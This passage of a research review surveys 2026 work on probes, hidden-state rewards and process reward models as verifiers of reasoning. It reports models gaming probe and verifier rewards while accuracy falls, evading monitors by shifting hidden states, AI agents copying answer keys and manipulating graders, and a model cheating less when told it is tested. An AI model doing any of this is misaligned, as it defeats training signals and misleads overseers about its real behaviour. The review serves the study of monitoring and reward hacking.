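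*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two training runs in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. The paper's alternative sorts each solution's tokens by certainty, compares solutions at several points in that ranking, and rewards only those that beat at least three quarters of the others in the group. The table gives average accuracy over 12 benchmarks, using the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy for self-certainty and GRPO, and the last checkpoint for the selective version.

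| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Selective version | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The selective version did better than training on correct answers for both Qwen models. It would be surprising if confidence were a better training signal than correct answers, so the GRPO runs may have had room for improvement. The method rewards whole solutions, so it doesn't show which step should be credited.

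### Rewards from hidden states

*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) assigns credit within a solution by comparing the hidden states in each span of text between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. This requires no step labels or extra model, but the distance can reflect anything that differs between right and wrong solutions, including harmless steps that follow an error. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a reward for correct solutions whose hidden states resemble each other at a chosen position. A solution that reached the right answer through a wrong step could also earn that reward.

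The most detailed test concerns factual claims rather than reasoning steps. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose whether to keep, retract or correct it. A second set of probes scored the retraction or correction, and the reward was that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

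The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use. In that setting, the probes caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of their flags were right.

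Computing the probe rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its labels would also affect the evaluation.

### How training can break the link

A probe learns whatever features accompany sound steps in its training data, and these may include features that don't make a step sound, such as a methodical style. This does little harm while the model keeps writing as before. But when the probe's score is used as a reward, reinforcement learning reinforces any change that raises it, and style may be easier to change than reasoning. Training can also change the hidden states directly. Since a linear probe measures them along a single direction, a shift in that direction can raise the score while the model makes the same errors.

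*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, studied a small Qwen model that had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.98. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

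A second run started from an earlier version of the model, and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Every solution contained at least three stock features, such as "step by step" or numbered points, compared with 15% of solutions after ordinary training. One solution opened with a careful-looking analysis and then used the number 97 twice, which the rules forbid.

The same probe was useful when it had less influence. Choosing among 16 solutions by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% without further training. Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's score by the result of a program that checked the answer, which kept the reward for a wrong solution at or below 0.1. Accuracy then reached 61.1%, compared with 58.3% using the program alone. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no collapse. However, this safeguard needs a reliable answer checker, and an internal reward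 would be most valuable for tasks that don't have one.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides evidence that training against a probe can shift a model's hidden states. A Llama model's states crossed the boundary of a fixed probe for harmful text within the first five training steps. The paper also tests probes that keep learning during training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that new probes trained after this kind of optimisation recovered high accuracy, so the hidden states still contained information about toxicity. However, this is a mild test because toxic language is easy to recognise in the text.

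Prasad and colleagues prevented this kind of shift by calculating the reward from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, corrections chosen with the probes were equally good whether the probes used the frozen copy's states or the trained model's. This is the best evidence that optimisation need not ruin a probe, though the researchers accept that longer training might. Under this report's definitions, the reward becomes an output-based check, because the frozen copy processes text that another model wrote. Using a frozen copy would not have stopped the stylistic tricks in the Stanford project, which were visible in the text.

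### Process reward models under the same pressure

A process reward model (PRM) has its own fixed weights, so training another model can't change the states that the PRM computes for a given text. In this respect it is like the frozen copy, and safer than a probe on the current states of the model in training. But the model can still learn to get high scores for wrong steps that the PRM fails to detect, as *VeriGate* warns. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a direct test, which is to train a model on PRM scores alone and track whether its accuracy rises with them.

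*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that accurate process rewards can improve a model substantially, but a verifier that errs in a predictable direction can make it worse. The task was to explain which input features determined a decision, and a program could check every explanation exactly. With the exact check as the reward, the average score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 in 150 training steps. Rewarding only the outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The researchers then trained the same model with a weaker verifier that tested whether the listed features were sufficient. That verifier's score reached 0.94, but the true score fell to 0.67. The model had learned to list extra features, in one case eight where only three mattered, because a longer list is more likely to be sufficient.

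### Probes for cheating by AI agents

AI agents can also earn rewards by cheating, for example by copying an answer key or manipulating the program that grades them. Developers call this reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes internal probes for it. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples include copying remembered solutions against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do and still solve the task honestly. The rates count whole attempts, so they don't show at which step the cheating began.

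Goodfire computed the signal as the difference between average hidden states on simple synthetic code examples. To interpret it, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine learning system that hid information it would need later. These texts describe cheating but are not examples of it. The signal may therefore respond partly to the topic of cheating, and it might also activate when an agent considers cheating but decides against it.

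The probes detected cheating that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. This test addresses the central question more directly than most of the mathematical tests because it compares the probes with language models rather than word counts. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often the probes flagged honest attempts. A probe that flagged every attempt would also catch all the cheating another monitor missed, and on a benchmark where 96% of attempts involve cheating, 96% of its flags would be correct.

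A probe for cheating may be useless for finding reasoning mistakes. Unlike a mistake, cheating can consist entirely of locally valid steps, as when an agent correctly infers where the answer key is, opens it and copies the answer. This is cheating because the developer didn't want the agent to get the answer that way. The model has to represent the shortcut in some form to take it, but it can make a slip such as 36 − 8 = 26 without representing that the result is false.

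Cheating can also depend on whether a model has been told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, added a line to one task stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. There is no obvious reason to expect such a line to prevent a subtraction error.

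Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause an attempt or to find flawed tasks that invite cheating, neither of which rewards the model for a low probe score. Penalising flagged attempts does reward low scores, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead confine what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed.

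*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) first used simple probes on the last token or the average state, but models easily evaded them as responses grew longer. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most was more robust. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, and it still detected cheating after further training made cheating more common. Using the same internal representation to guide training produced more honest solutions than training without it.

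### Who can run an internal verifier

Anyone can in principle obtain the hidden states of an open model, but capturing them from the largest models takes a lot of engineering. Goodfire explains that Kimi K2 has to be split across eight processors. Recording the states on each one may yield only fragments or eight copies of the same data, and the states for a single document arrive in several batches.

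Each new model also needs its own probe and labels, but an existing probe may still work after an update to the same model. In the Stanford project, a probe trained before reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.953 afterwards, compared with 0.982 for a new probe. A developer would still need new labelled traces after each update to check whether the old probe works.

Outside auditors of a closed model usually get only its text and perhaps some token probabilities, so they are limited to output-based checks, such as a process reward model, a generative verifier or a probe on an open model that reads the text. Some commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so auditors can't check the actual steps.

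Developers can do more with their own models than outsiders can. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates hidden states into written descriptions. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal states indicated that it was being evaluated but its text didn't mention this. The company released the training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders can study the method, but they can't repeat the audit of Claude.

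A developer could let an auditor test an internal verifier without handing over the weights. The auditor would collect full traces from the model, label the steps and keep the labels secret. The developer would run the traces through the model again and return a score for each step, and the auditor would compare the scores with the labels. If the developer returned hidden states instead, the auditor could train its own probe. Either way, the auditor would need to know whether the developer had used the same probe, or a similar one, as a reward during training.
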